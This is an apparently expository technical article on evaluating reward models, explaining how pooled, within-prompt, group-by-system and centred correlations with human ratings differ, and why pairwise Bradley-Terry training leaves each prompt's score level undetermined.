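# Pooled and within-prompt rank correlation in the evaluation of reward models

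## Reward models, human ratings and rank correlation

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response to it and returns one number, meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Most reward models are language models. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction, which adds a linear layer to the end of a language model that has already had some training on example answers. This layer converts the model's internal representation of the whole text into a single score. The score has no unit, so a 3.1 means little without another score to compare it with.

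Developers check a reward model by comparing its scores with human judgement, often using a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of values move together. A pooled correlation covers all responses to all prompts, whereas a within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt. The two can differ greatly for the same reward model on the same data, and which one a developer should care about depends on what the scores are for.

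### What the scores are for

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists reinforcement learning, data filtering and inference-time methods such as best-of-n sampling among the uses of reward models. In best-of-n sampling, the simplest of these, a language model writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Scores for other prompts don't affect the choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. With a perfect scorer, the user gets the 0.90 response. If the scorer gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality drops to about 0.74.

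In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some algorithms compare the rewards of answers to the same prompt when making this adjustment. ReMax, one of the two algorithms Chen and colleagues use, takes each answer's reward and subtracts the reward of the answer the model would give if it always chose the most likely next word.

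In filtering, by contrast, responses to unrelated prompts compete for the same places. An answer to a coding question may displace a poem written for another prompt, so it matters whether their scores are on a common scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to score 1,512 responses, four for each of 378 prompts. For each model, they kept the 454 responses with the highest scores, regardless of prompt. The selected sets had average human ratings between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

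Finally, one can use a reward model to compare whole systems, such as language models, that each answer many prompts. The individual scores then matter only through each system's total or average. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *HOW TO EVALUATE REWARD MODELS FOR RLHF*, derive a ranking of 20 language models from each reward model's outputs and compare it with the ranking from human votes. A reward model could score many individual responses wrongly and still produce a roughly correct ranking, provided its errors do not favour particular systems.

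### Preferences, ratings and the table behind them

One of the two ways people can judge responses is by pairwise preference, where someone says which of two responses to the same prompt they like better. The preferred response is usually labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Frick and colleagues use 16,038 such votes, cast by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks one.

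Reward models are usually trained on preferences. Training pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one, so it acts on the difference between two scores under one prompt. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that, in the statistical model behind this training, the data determine the scores only up to an additive constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt when every comparison stays within a prompt.

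Preferences can also be used to test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs under one prompt that it orders as people do. Frick and colleagues leave out votes where the visitor declared a tie. Malik and colleagues make the test harder in most of their benchmark by comparing one correct response with three wrong ones, which lowers the success rate of guessing from 50% to 25%.

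A rating is a number given to a single response. In HelpSteer, the data set behind the filtering example above, one annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. In SummEval, a collection of news summaries, three annotators scored each summary from 1 to 5, so the average has 13 possible values. Ratings, unlike preferences, allow comparisons between responses to different prompts, which a correlation across prompts requires. However, an annotator's 3 for a cooking question may not mean the same as a 3 for a legal one.

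The data can be arranged in a table with one row for each of M prompts and one column for each of N systems. The cell in row i and column j holds system j's response to prompt i, the human rating $h_{ij}$ and the reward model's score $s_{ij}$. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, use such a table for automatic metrics of text quality, which have raised the same problem for longer than reward models have. SummEval has 100 rows and 16 columns, so it has 1,600 cells. These tables typically have many more rows than columns.

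A design is balanced when every system answers every prompt, so that no cell is empty. SummEval is balanced, but the Chatbot Arena votes are far from it because each vote compares two of the 20 models on one prompt, which leaves 18 cells of its row empty.

"The correlation between scores and ratings" is ambiguous unless one specifies how to compute it. One can correlate over all the table's cells at once, along each row, down each column, or between the column averages, and the results can differ.

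### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Besides choosing the cells, one has to choose a coefficient. Take n responses with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and ratings $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and write $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{h}$ for the two averages. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation between the two comes to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (s_k - \bar{s})(h_k - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (s_k - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_k (h_k - \bar{h})^2}}$$

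A response adds to the numerator when its score and rating are both above average or both below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other below. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and +1.

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks. Replace the lowest score by 1, the next lowest by 2 and so on, do the same with the ratings, and insert the ranks into the formula above. If no two scores and no two ratings are equal, the result simplifies to

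$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of response k.

Kendall's coefficient starts from pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if the response with the higher rating also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no equal values,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tie is a pair with equal scores or equal ratings, and it counts as neither concordant nor discordant. Ties are common when annotators have only five numbers to choose from. For Spearman, tied responses share the average of the ranks they occupy, and one goes back to the Pearson formula. For Kendall, the usual remedy is the variant

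$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_s)(C + D + T_h)}}$$

where $T_s$ counts the pairs that tie on the score only and $T_h$ those that tie on the rating only.

Here are all three on five invented responses to a single prompt.

| Response | Human rating | Reward score | Rank of rating | Rank of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| d | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
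| e | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The scores and the ratings both average 2. The products of their deviations from the mean sum to 8 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 14 = 23, and the squared deviations sum to 70 for the scores and 10 for the ratings, so Pearson's r = 23/√700 ≈ 0.87. The two rankings differ by one place for b and for c and agree on the other responses, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.90. The five responses form ten pairs. Only the pair of b and c is discordant, because people preferred c and the reward model scored b higher, so Kendall's τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

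Because these responses all answer one prompt, the pairwise accuracy is 9 out of 10, and one can move between the two figures directly: without ties, τ equals twice the accuracy minus one. A Kendall correlation of 0.5 therefore means that scores and ratings agree on the order of three pairs in four. (Which pairs those are will matter a good deal.)

If the score of response e rises from 9 to 29, the order stays the same, and so do ρ and τ, but r falls to 0.77 because the points lie further from a straight line. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) notes that a perfectly monotonic relation gives Spearman and Kendall correlations of 1 even where Pearson's is lower. Rank correlation suits reward models rather well because their scores have no natural unit, and picking the top response, or the top 30 percent of a pool, depends only on the order of the scores.

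A drawback of rank coefficients is that they treat a swap between two nearly equal items as seriously as a swap between items further apart in quality, if the ranks involved are the same. According to the survey, the yearly competition for machine translation metrics moved to Pearson for comparing whole systems in 2014, because many pairs of systems differ very little and Spearman and Kendall heavily penalize a metric that reverses them. Gao and colleagues compared the coefficients on 30 evaluation sets and found that Pearson was, overall, the best at telling two metrics apart and Kendall the worst. The choice of coefficient therefore matters, but it does not determine which responses are compared with each other.

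### What a correlation of 0.5 leaves open

Many readers would take it as good news if a developer reported that a reward model's scores correlate at 0.5 with human ratings, over thousands of responses to hundreds of prompts. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, treats a Spearman correlation of 0.50 as the conventional threshold for a strong one. Its own model reaches 0.42 or 0.55, depending on the output format, over 1,000 randomly drawn test instances. Landesberg observes that teams who see a correlation of about 0.5 often assume they can safely optimise against the scores. Does such a correlation mean that the better of two responses to the same prompt will usually get the higher score?

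This example has three prompts and three systems, with ratings from 1 to 9 and two invented reward models, A and B. Each cell lists the values for systems 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| | Human ratings | Scores of model A | Scores of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Prompt 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

The nine responses form 36 pairs. Model A ranks every response to prompt 1 above every response to prompt 2, whereas people did the reverse, so nine pairs are discordant and the other 27 are concordant. Model B also has nine discordant and 27 concordant pairs. Both models therefore have a pooled Kendall correlation of (27 − 9)/36 = 0.5.

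Model A ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, so best-of-n sampling with it always selects the best one, while model B reverses the order within each prompt and always selects the worst. Spearman's coefficient over the pooled responses is still higher for B (0.80) than for A (0.55).

A reward model like B, which reverses every preference, would fail the most basic test of accuracy and is not expected in practice, but milder cases occur. Landesberg had GPT-5 grade four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the grades with reference scores that came with the data. The pooled Pearson correlation was 0.47, but the response with the highest grade was the best of its four only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Choosing by grade achieved 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one.

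This case differs somewhat from the developer's. GPT-5 served as a language-model judge, a general model instructed to grade, without special training as a reward model, and the reference scores were stored labels rather than fresh human ratings. Some of the shortfall also comes from coarse grading, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and often gave several candidates the same one. Still, the judge was rather poor at picking the best response even though its scores had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with the reference scores over a large set of real prompts.

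A developer who wants to know about a reward model's choices between responses to the same prompt can measure them directly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), for instance, computes Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients for each prompt and averages them across prompts. For the table above, that average is +1 for model A and −1 for model B.

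## Why pairwise training leaves each prompt's score level undetermined

Model A in the table above scores every response to prompt 1 three points higher than people rated it, and every response to prompt 2 three points lower. Without these two shifts, its pooled Kendall correlation would be 1 instead of 0.5. A constant added to the scores of all responses to one prompt is called a per-prompt offset. Model A has the same loss in preference training as a copy of it without the offsets, as the formula for the loss shows.

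### The loss contains only differences

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of a person preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ under prompt x depends on the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the annotator made:

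$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons. The loss is 0.31 for a pair whose scores differ by 1 in the right direction, and 1.31 if they differ by 1 in the wrong direction.

Now replace the reward model r by $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, where c can be any function of the prompt alone. For two responses to the same prompt,

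$$\begin{aligned} r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) &= \big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] \\ &= r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) \end{aligned}$$

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x doesn't change the difference between any two of those scores, so the loss on each comparison stays the same. Pairwise accuracy doesn't change either, because it depends only on the sign of that difference. In best-of-n sampling, all n candidates gain the same c(x), so the same candidate still has the highest score.

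*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Its first lemma states that equivalent reward functions imply the same preference probabilities, which the paper describes as a well-known under-specification of this family of models. A class of reward functions can therefore reproduce people's preferences exactly without containing the true reward, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points out.

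The second lemma is that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal language model under reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty. An offset multiplies all of these weights by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are divided by their sum to get probabilities.

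Rafailov and colleagues use this freedom to train the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They treat $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ as the score of a response. These scores have a definite level for each prompt because the probabilities must sum to one. But that level comes from a convention about which member of the equivalence class to use, and it carries no information about whether people like the responses to one prompt better than those to another.

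The same freedom exists if one splits the reward over tokens (the pieces of text a language model generates one at a time), as *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) does. One can assign a number Φ to every partial text, with Φ = 0 for finished texts, and add to each token's reward the change in Φ that the token causes. Over a whole response, these changes sum to minus the prompt's Φ, which is the same for every response to that prompt. The paper's result holds provided the compared responses start from the same state, meaning the same prompt.

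### One free constant per connected group of responses

We can see why this condition matters by drawing the data as a graph, with a point for every response and a line between any two responses that someone has compared. With enough votes on a pair, we can estimate the first response's score minus the second's as $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the share of votes for the first. These differences add up along a path, so if a path connects two responses, the data determine the difference between their scores even if nobody compared them directly.

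If no path connects two responses, the data don't determine the difference between their scores. A connected component is a set of responses joined by paths, with no line leading out of it. Adding 5 to every score in a component leaves the difference along each line unchanged, so the loss stays the same. The votes therefore determine the scores up to one free constant for each component.

A connected graph has only one such constant, and it is harmless. Fang and colleagues list the usual ways to remove it, making the scores sum to zero or setting one score to zero, and note that a global ranking requires a connected graph. Rankings of language models meet this requirement. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a Chatbot Arena ranking of 130 models based on more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each point in that graph is a model,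 and a vote on any prompt can link two models.

In reward modelling the points are responses, and no line joins responses to different prompts. If annotators compared every pair under every prompt for the 1,512 HelpSteer responses in the filtering example, they would determine 1,134 differences and leave 378 constants free, one for each prompt. Real preference data are much sparser. Sun and colleagues note that a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons and each component is a single pair. If a prompt has two such pairs, the votes alone do not determine how the responses in one pair compare with those in the other.

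In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out in general terms which changes to a reward function leave the data the same, and which leave the result of a given use the same. An ambiguity in the data is harmless for that use if every change that preserves the data also preserves the result. By this criterion, same-prompt preferences are sufficient for best-of-n sampling but not for keeping the best 30 percent of a pool.

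One of their theorems covers comparisons between whole sequences of actions. It concludes that these comparisons leave only one constant in the total reward undetermined, shared by all starting points. This is consistent with the graph argument because the theorem allows comparisons between sequences with different starting points. If we treat the starting point as the prompt, these are comparisons across prompts, and they join the graph into one component.

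### Offsets, scales and monotone distortions

An offset is only one way the scores for one prompt can be misaligned with those for another. They might also be twice as spread out, or compressed at the top. These distortions also preserve the order within each prompt but, unlike an offset, they usually change the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Change to the scores | Bradley-Terry loss | Pairwise accuracy and best-of-n | Order across prompts |
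|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant c(x) for each prompt | Same | Same | Can change |
| Multiply by a positive factor a(x) for each prompt | Usually changes | Same | Can change |
| Apply a different increasing function for each prompt | Usually changes | Same | Can change |
| Apply the same increasing function for all prompts | Usually changes | Same | Same |

Increasing a score difference from 1 to 2, for instance, raises the predicted probability that the first response is preferred from 73% to 88%, which increases the loss if 73% of people prefer it. Skalse and colleagues explain that choices with this kind of random error reveal the size of a difference, whereas error-free choices reveal only the order. They add that recovering the size depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. With one vote per pair, a reward model can estimate the size of a difference only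 by treating similar pairs alike.

The differences between a prompt's fitted scores reflect both the quality of the responses and how much annotators agree. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of a response, and that the difference between two biases follows the same distribution for all prompts. Suppose instead that the spread of the biases, $b(x)$, varies by prompt, and call the true value $u$. The probability of a preference is then $\sigma\big((u_1 - u_2)/b(x)\big)$, and the fitted score is $u/b(x) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the prompt's undetermined score level. A prompt on which annotators mostly agree therefore gets more widely spread scores than one on which tastes vary, even if its responses differ no more in quality.

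Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick good responses needs only to preserve their order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough. Their argument holds for responses to the same prompt, but it holds across prompts only if the transformation is the same for all of them.

### What sets the level in a trained network

A trained reward model gives every response a definite score, so something other than the votes must have set the offsets. In a model that stores one number for each response, a step of gradient descent on a pair with difference d would raise the chosen score in proportion to 1 − σ(d) and lower the rejected score by the same amount. The average of the two scores would not change, so each prompt's level would stay where it was before training.

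A neural network does not store a separate score level for each prompt, and what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on others through shared weights. Its final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$. If the features stay fixed, a comparison moves the weights $w$ in the direction of $h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)$. A feature with the same value for both responses, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out of this difference. Its weight keeps its initial value or, if training uses weight decay regularisation, shrinks towards zero. Human judgements therefore do not determine the topic's contribution to the score.

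Features that differ between responses to the same prompt can affect the prompt's average score. Suppose that annotators prefer the longer of two responses 73% of the time when it has 100 extra words, and that length is the network's only feature. The network learns a weight of 0.01 per word. Responses to an essay prompt average 600 words and responses to a question about a capital city average 20, so the essays score 5.8 points higher on average. Annotators never compared responses across the two prompts, so this gap comes entirely from the assumption that each extra word adds the same amount to the score for every prompt. A network with other features could fit the votes equally well while assigning the two prompts other average scores.

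In practice, training also changes the features, and prompt features mix with response features. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could predict between 7% and 31% of the variance in the average score per prompt from a numerical summary of the prompt's text, depending on the reward model. They also split 356 single-turn prompts by length. All 17 scorers they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by between 0.02 and 0.39 standard deviations, and for 15 of the 17 the 95% interval excluded zero. The human ratings differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero.

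Some of the level also comes from the responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", the scores still clustered by the original prompt. One would expect this if a network rewards features that responses to the same prompt share, like length in the example above.

### Data that would fix the level

The direct remedy is to compare responses across prompts. If a person compares response y to prompt x with response y′ to prompt x′, the difference of the shifted scores is

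$$r'(x,y) - r'(x',y') = r(x,y) - r(x',y') + c(x) - c(x')$$

When a comparison pairs responses to two different prompts, the prompts' offsets cancel only if they are equal, so a wrong gap between them raises the loss. In the graph, this comparison is a line linking two components. If the responses to each of M prompts are already connected, M − 1 well-placed lines would connect the whole graph, although each line would need many votes to estimate a difference precisely.

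Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and they argue on theoretical grounds that annotation across prompts is better. However, it is hard to decide what to ask the annotators. People are used to choosing between two recipes for the same dish, but to choose between a recipe and a contract summary they must judge how well each serves its own purpose, and they may simply prefer the topic they like.

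The alternative is to train on ratings, with the squared difference between score and rating as the loss. For the n responses to one prompt, with average score $\bar r$ and average rating $\bar h$, this loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big[(r_j - \bar r) - (h_j - \bar h)\big]^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

An offset leaves the first part unchanged and turns the second into $(\bar r + c(x) - \bar h)^2$, which is smallest when the average score equals the average rating. Model A has a squared error of 9 on every response to prompts 1 and 2, so minimizing squared error would remove its offsets. The level it would then learn is only as good as the ratings and includes any difference in how strictly annotators rate different topics.

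### How much scores vary between prompts

To see how far apart the prompts lie in practice, one can split the variance of the scores into a part between prompts, $\sigma_a^2$, and a part within prompts, $\sigma_e^2$. The between-prompt share is $\sigma_a^2/(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. With n responses per prompt, the usual estimate is

$$\frac{B - W}{B + (n-1)W}$$

where B is n times the variance of the prompt averages and W is the average variance within a prompt. The estimate is near 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts (it can be slightly negative by chance), and it is 1 if all responses to a prompt have the same score.

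Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated this share for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the validation sets of HelpSteer and its successor, HelpSteer2, which has two rated responses per prompt.

| Scores | Trained on | Share on HelpSteer2 | Share on HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Preferences | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Preferences | 0.45 | 0.65 |
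| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Preferences | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Human helpfulness ratings | | −0.01 | 0.26 |

Among 18 scorers measured on HelpSteer, including three language-model judges, the share of score variance that lay between prompts ranged from 0.45 to 0.65. Every scorer had a larger share than the human ratings did.

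The table doesn't support reading the gap between 0.26 and these figures as the size of the arbitrary offsets. Three of the six models learned from ratings, with a loss that penalises a wrong prompt average, and their shares overlap with those of the other three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, two general models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski simply asked for ratings, had shares of 0.60 and 0.55 on HelpSteer.

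Random errors in HelpSteer's single ratings add to the variance within prompts, which lowers the human share. Corrected for this, the share would be between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable we assume the annotators are. At the upper end, much of the gap disappears. The correction makes no difference on HelpSteer2, because the share there is already about zero. But HelpSteer2's annotators rated the responses to a prompt one after the other and may have used the scale partly to rank them, which would hide real differences between prompts.

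The share also does not show whether the prompts are in the right order. In the example with three prompts, the human ratings have prompt averages of 2, 5 and 8 and a variance of 1 within each prompt, so their share is (27 − 1)/(27 + 2) ≈ 0.90. Model A has averages of 5, 2 and 8 and the same share.

Better evidence comes from training runs that differ only in the random seed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters five times with the Bradley-Terry loss and five times on ratings of the same responses. On HelpSteer, the share ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 across the Bradley-Terry runs and from 0.43 to 0.48 across the rating runs. The two groups used different training settings, but with the rating runs' settings, the Bradley-Terry average was still 0.60, compared with 0.45. This would be expected if the votes don't determine the level and chance partly does. However,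 pairwise accuracy also varied more across the Bradley-Terry runs (0.63 to 0.71) than across the rating runs (0.67 to 0.69), so the seed affected more than the offsets.

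## Ways to compute the correlation, and which ones offsets can change

Offsets don't affect the training loss, but they can change the correlation a developer reports, depending on which cells of the table the calculation includes.

In this section's example, three systems (A, B and C) each answer three prompts, and the human ratings run from 1 to 9. One reward model gives every response its human rating. The other gives the human rating plus an offset of 20 for prompt 1, 10 for prompt 2 and 0 for prompt 3. Each cell lists the values for A, B and C in that order.

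| | Human ratings | Scores without offsets | Scores with offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 21, 22, 23 |
| Prompt 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 14, 15, 16 |
| Prompt 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 |

If annotators always prefer the response with the higher rating, both reward models have an average loss of 0.25 over the nine same-prompt comparisons. The model without offsets scores +1 on all six correlations defined below, so any lower value for the other model comes from its offsets.

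### Correlations as comparisons of pairs

Kendall's coefficient counts pairs of responses, and one can write Pearson's in terms of pairs too. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, prove that the Pearson correlation between two lists of numbers equals the Pearson correlation between all the differences within those lists. The proof rests on the identity

$$\sum_k (s_k - \bar{s})(h_k - \bar{h}) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_k \sum_l (s_k - s_l)(h_k - h_l)$$

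The sums of squares in the denominator of r satisfy the same identity, so the factor 1/(2n) cancels. A pair of responses raises Pearson's numerator if the response with the higher score also has the higher rating, and pairs with larger differences count for more. The same holds for Spearman's coefficient, with ranks in place of values.

Offsets cancel only between responses to the same prompt (or to prompts with equal offsets), so they can affect a correlation between individual scores and ratings if and only if it compares responses to different prompts.

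Of the 36 pairs in the example, nine share a prompt, nine share a system and 18 share neither. Same-prompt pairs are much rarer in larger tables. With M prompts and N systems, they make up (N − 1)/(MN − 1) of all pairs, which is less than 1% for SummEval's 100 articles and 16 systems.

### Pooled, within-prompt and group-by-system

The three basic designs differ only in how they group the cells before correlating them. The formulas below follow *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023). In each formula, "corr" can be any of the three coefficients, and the subscript shows which index varies within one calculation.

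The pooled correlation uses all cells at once:

$$C_{\text{pooled}} = \operatorname{corr}_{i,j}\,(s_{ij},\, h_{ij})$$

The pooled correlation compares every response with every other and measures whether the higher-rated one tends to get the higher score. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) observe in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that, of the three designs, only this one tests whether a metric can recognise absolute quality, regardless of the input or the system that wrote the output. With offsets, the nine same-prompt pairs in the example are still concordant but the other 27 are discordant, so Kendall's τ = (9 − 27)/36 = −0.5. The responses to prompts 1 and 3 are each off by six ranks, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 216)/720 = −0.8.

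The within-prompt correlation treats each row separately and averages the results:

$$C_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \operatorname{corr}_{j}\,(s_{ij},\, h_{ij})$$

The within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt and measures how well the scores order the candidates a user might get for that prompt. In the example, it is +1 with or without offsets. Each prompt's row has only N values, often few of them distinct, so ties and small groups cause problems.

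For Kendall's coefficient, one can also count the concordant and discordant pairs within each prompt, add up the counts, and compute a single τ from the totals. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of human evaluation for machine translation, describes a statistic that combines pairwise rankings from each source sentence this way, instead of using one list of all the scores. If no scores or ratings tie and every prompt has the same number of responses, this τ equals the average of the per-prompt coefficients.

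The group-by-system correlation treats each column separately:

$$C_{\text{by system}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \operatorname{corr}_{i}\,(s_{ij},\, h_{ij})$$

The within-system correlation compares one system's responses to different prompts, and measures whether the scores show which prompts the system handled well. Differences between systems can't affect the result, but offsets can change every comparison, because each pair involves two prompts. In the example, system A's ratings are 1, 4 and 7, and its scores with offsets are 21, 14 and 7. The correlation is −1 for each of systems A, B and C. A developer who saw only this figure would conclude that the reward model ranks responses in reverse order, although it would pick the best response to every prompt.

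### Correlating averages

The system-level correlation first averages each column and then correlates the N averages:

$$C_{\text{system}} = \operatorname{corr}_{j}\,(\bar{s}_{\cdot j},\, \bar{h}_{\cdot j}), \qquad \bar{s}_{\cdot j} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} s_{ij}$$

The system-level correlation measures how closely the reward model's ranking of systems matches people's. The three systems have average ratings of 4, 5 and 6 and, with offsets, average scores of 14, 15 and 16, so the correlation is +1. In a balanced design, the offsets raise every system's average score by the same amount, so they don't change this correlation.

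One could instead average each row and correlate the M prompt averages. In the example, the averages are 2, 5 and 8 for the ratings and 22, 15 and 8 for the scores, so their correlation is −1. Gao and colleagues mention this option only in a footnote, where they write that it may reflect how difficult the inputs are and has no significance for evaluation. For a reward model, though, it isolates the part of the scores that same-prompt preferences do not determine.

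### Removing the prompt's level before pooling

A simple way to remove the offsets is to subtract each prompt's average from its scores and ratings, and then pool what remains:

$$C_{\text{centred}} = \operatorname{corr}_{i,j}\,(s_{ij} - \bar{s}_{i\cdot},\; h_{ij} - \bar{h}_{i\cdot})$$

An offset adds the same amount to a response's score and to its prompt's average, so subtracting the average removes it. In the example, both reward models' centred scores and the centred ratings are −1, 0 and 1 for every prompt, and the correlation is +1.

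This design still compares responses to different prompts, but by how far each response is from its own prompt's average. It measures whether a response that people rated far above the others for its prompt also scores far above them.

Pairwise Difference Pearson, which DiIanni and Deutsch introduced for translation metrics, starts from differences between responses to the same prompt and computes one Pearson correlation over all of them:

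$$\text{PDP} = r_{i,j,k}\,(s_{ij} - s_{ik},\; h_{ij} - h_{ik})$$

The list includes each pair in both orders, so the result doesn't depend on how one numbers the systems. The design compares only pairs of responses to the same prompt and measures whether the scores reflect both which response is better and by how much. Both reward models in the example again get +1.

In a balanced design, where every prompt has N responses, Pairwise Difference Pearson equals the centred Pearson correlation. By the identity above, the products of the differences under one prompt sum to 2N times the sum of the products of its centred values. The same holds for the squares, so the factor 2N cancels. If prompts have different numbers of responses, the two correlations can differ, because Pairwise Difference Pearson weights each response by the number of responses to its prompt. For example, a response to a prompt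 with eight responses gets twice the weight of a response to a prompt with four.

The averaged within-prompt Pearson correlation differs from both of these measures because it gives every prompt equal weight. If people rate the responses to one prompt between 3.9 and 4.0 and those to another between 0 and 4, both prompts contribute equally to the average, but the second dominates the other two measures. DiIanni and Deutsch see this unequal weighting as an advantage of their measure, since a trivial error among otherwise perfect translations no longer looks like an extreme outlier.

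One can also compare two systems at a time by taking the difference between their automatic scores and the difference between their human ratings on each prompt, then correlating these differences across prompts. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) square this correlation and average it over all pairs of systems. The result estimates how much human annotation a metric could save in a method that combines a few human ratings with many automatic scores, so a value of 0.4 means about 40% fewer ratings. They warn against reading the result as agreement with people, because squaring removes the sign.

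Offsets cancel here as well, since each difference comes from a single prompt. The correlation measures how well the scores identify the prompts on which one system beats another by more than usual. It is undefined for the nine-score example, because the gap between any two systems is the same on every prompt.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi compared these correlations with the ones for each system's own scores on six translation data sets. The average size of the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.25 for differences and between 0.27 and 0.43 for the systems' own scores. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since some sentences are harder to translate than others and a metric's scores can reflect that. But a difference between two ratings also contains the annotation errors of both, which would lower the correlation even if prompts had no effect.

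### The same designs under other names

| Name used here | Other names |
|---|---|
| Pooled | No-grouping, global level |
| Within-prompt | Group-by-item, input level, segment grouping, segment-wise |
| Group-by-system | Item level, system grouping |

Two of the main papers use "item" for different correlations. The "group-by-item" correlation of Deutsch and colleagues compares the outputs for each item, meaning each input. Gao and colleagues call this "input level" and use "item level" for the correlation computed across inputs for each system. In the example with offsets, an "item" correlation is therefore +1 in one paper's terms and −1 in the other's.

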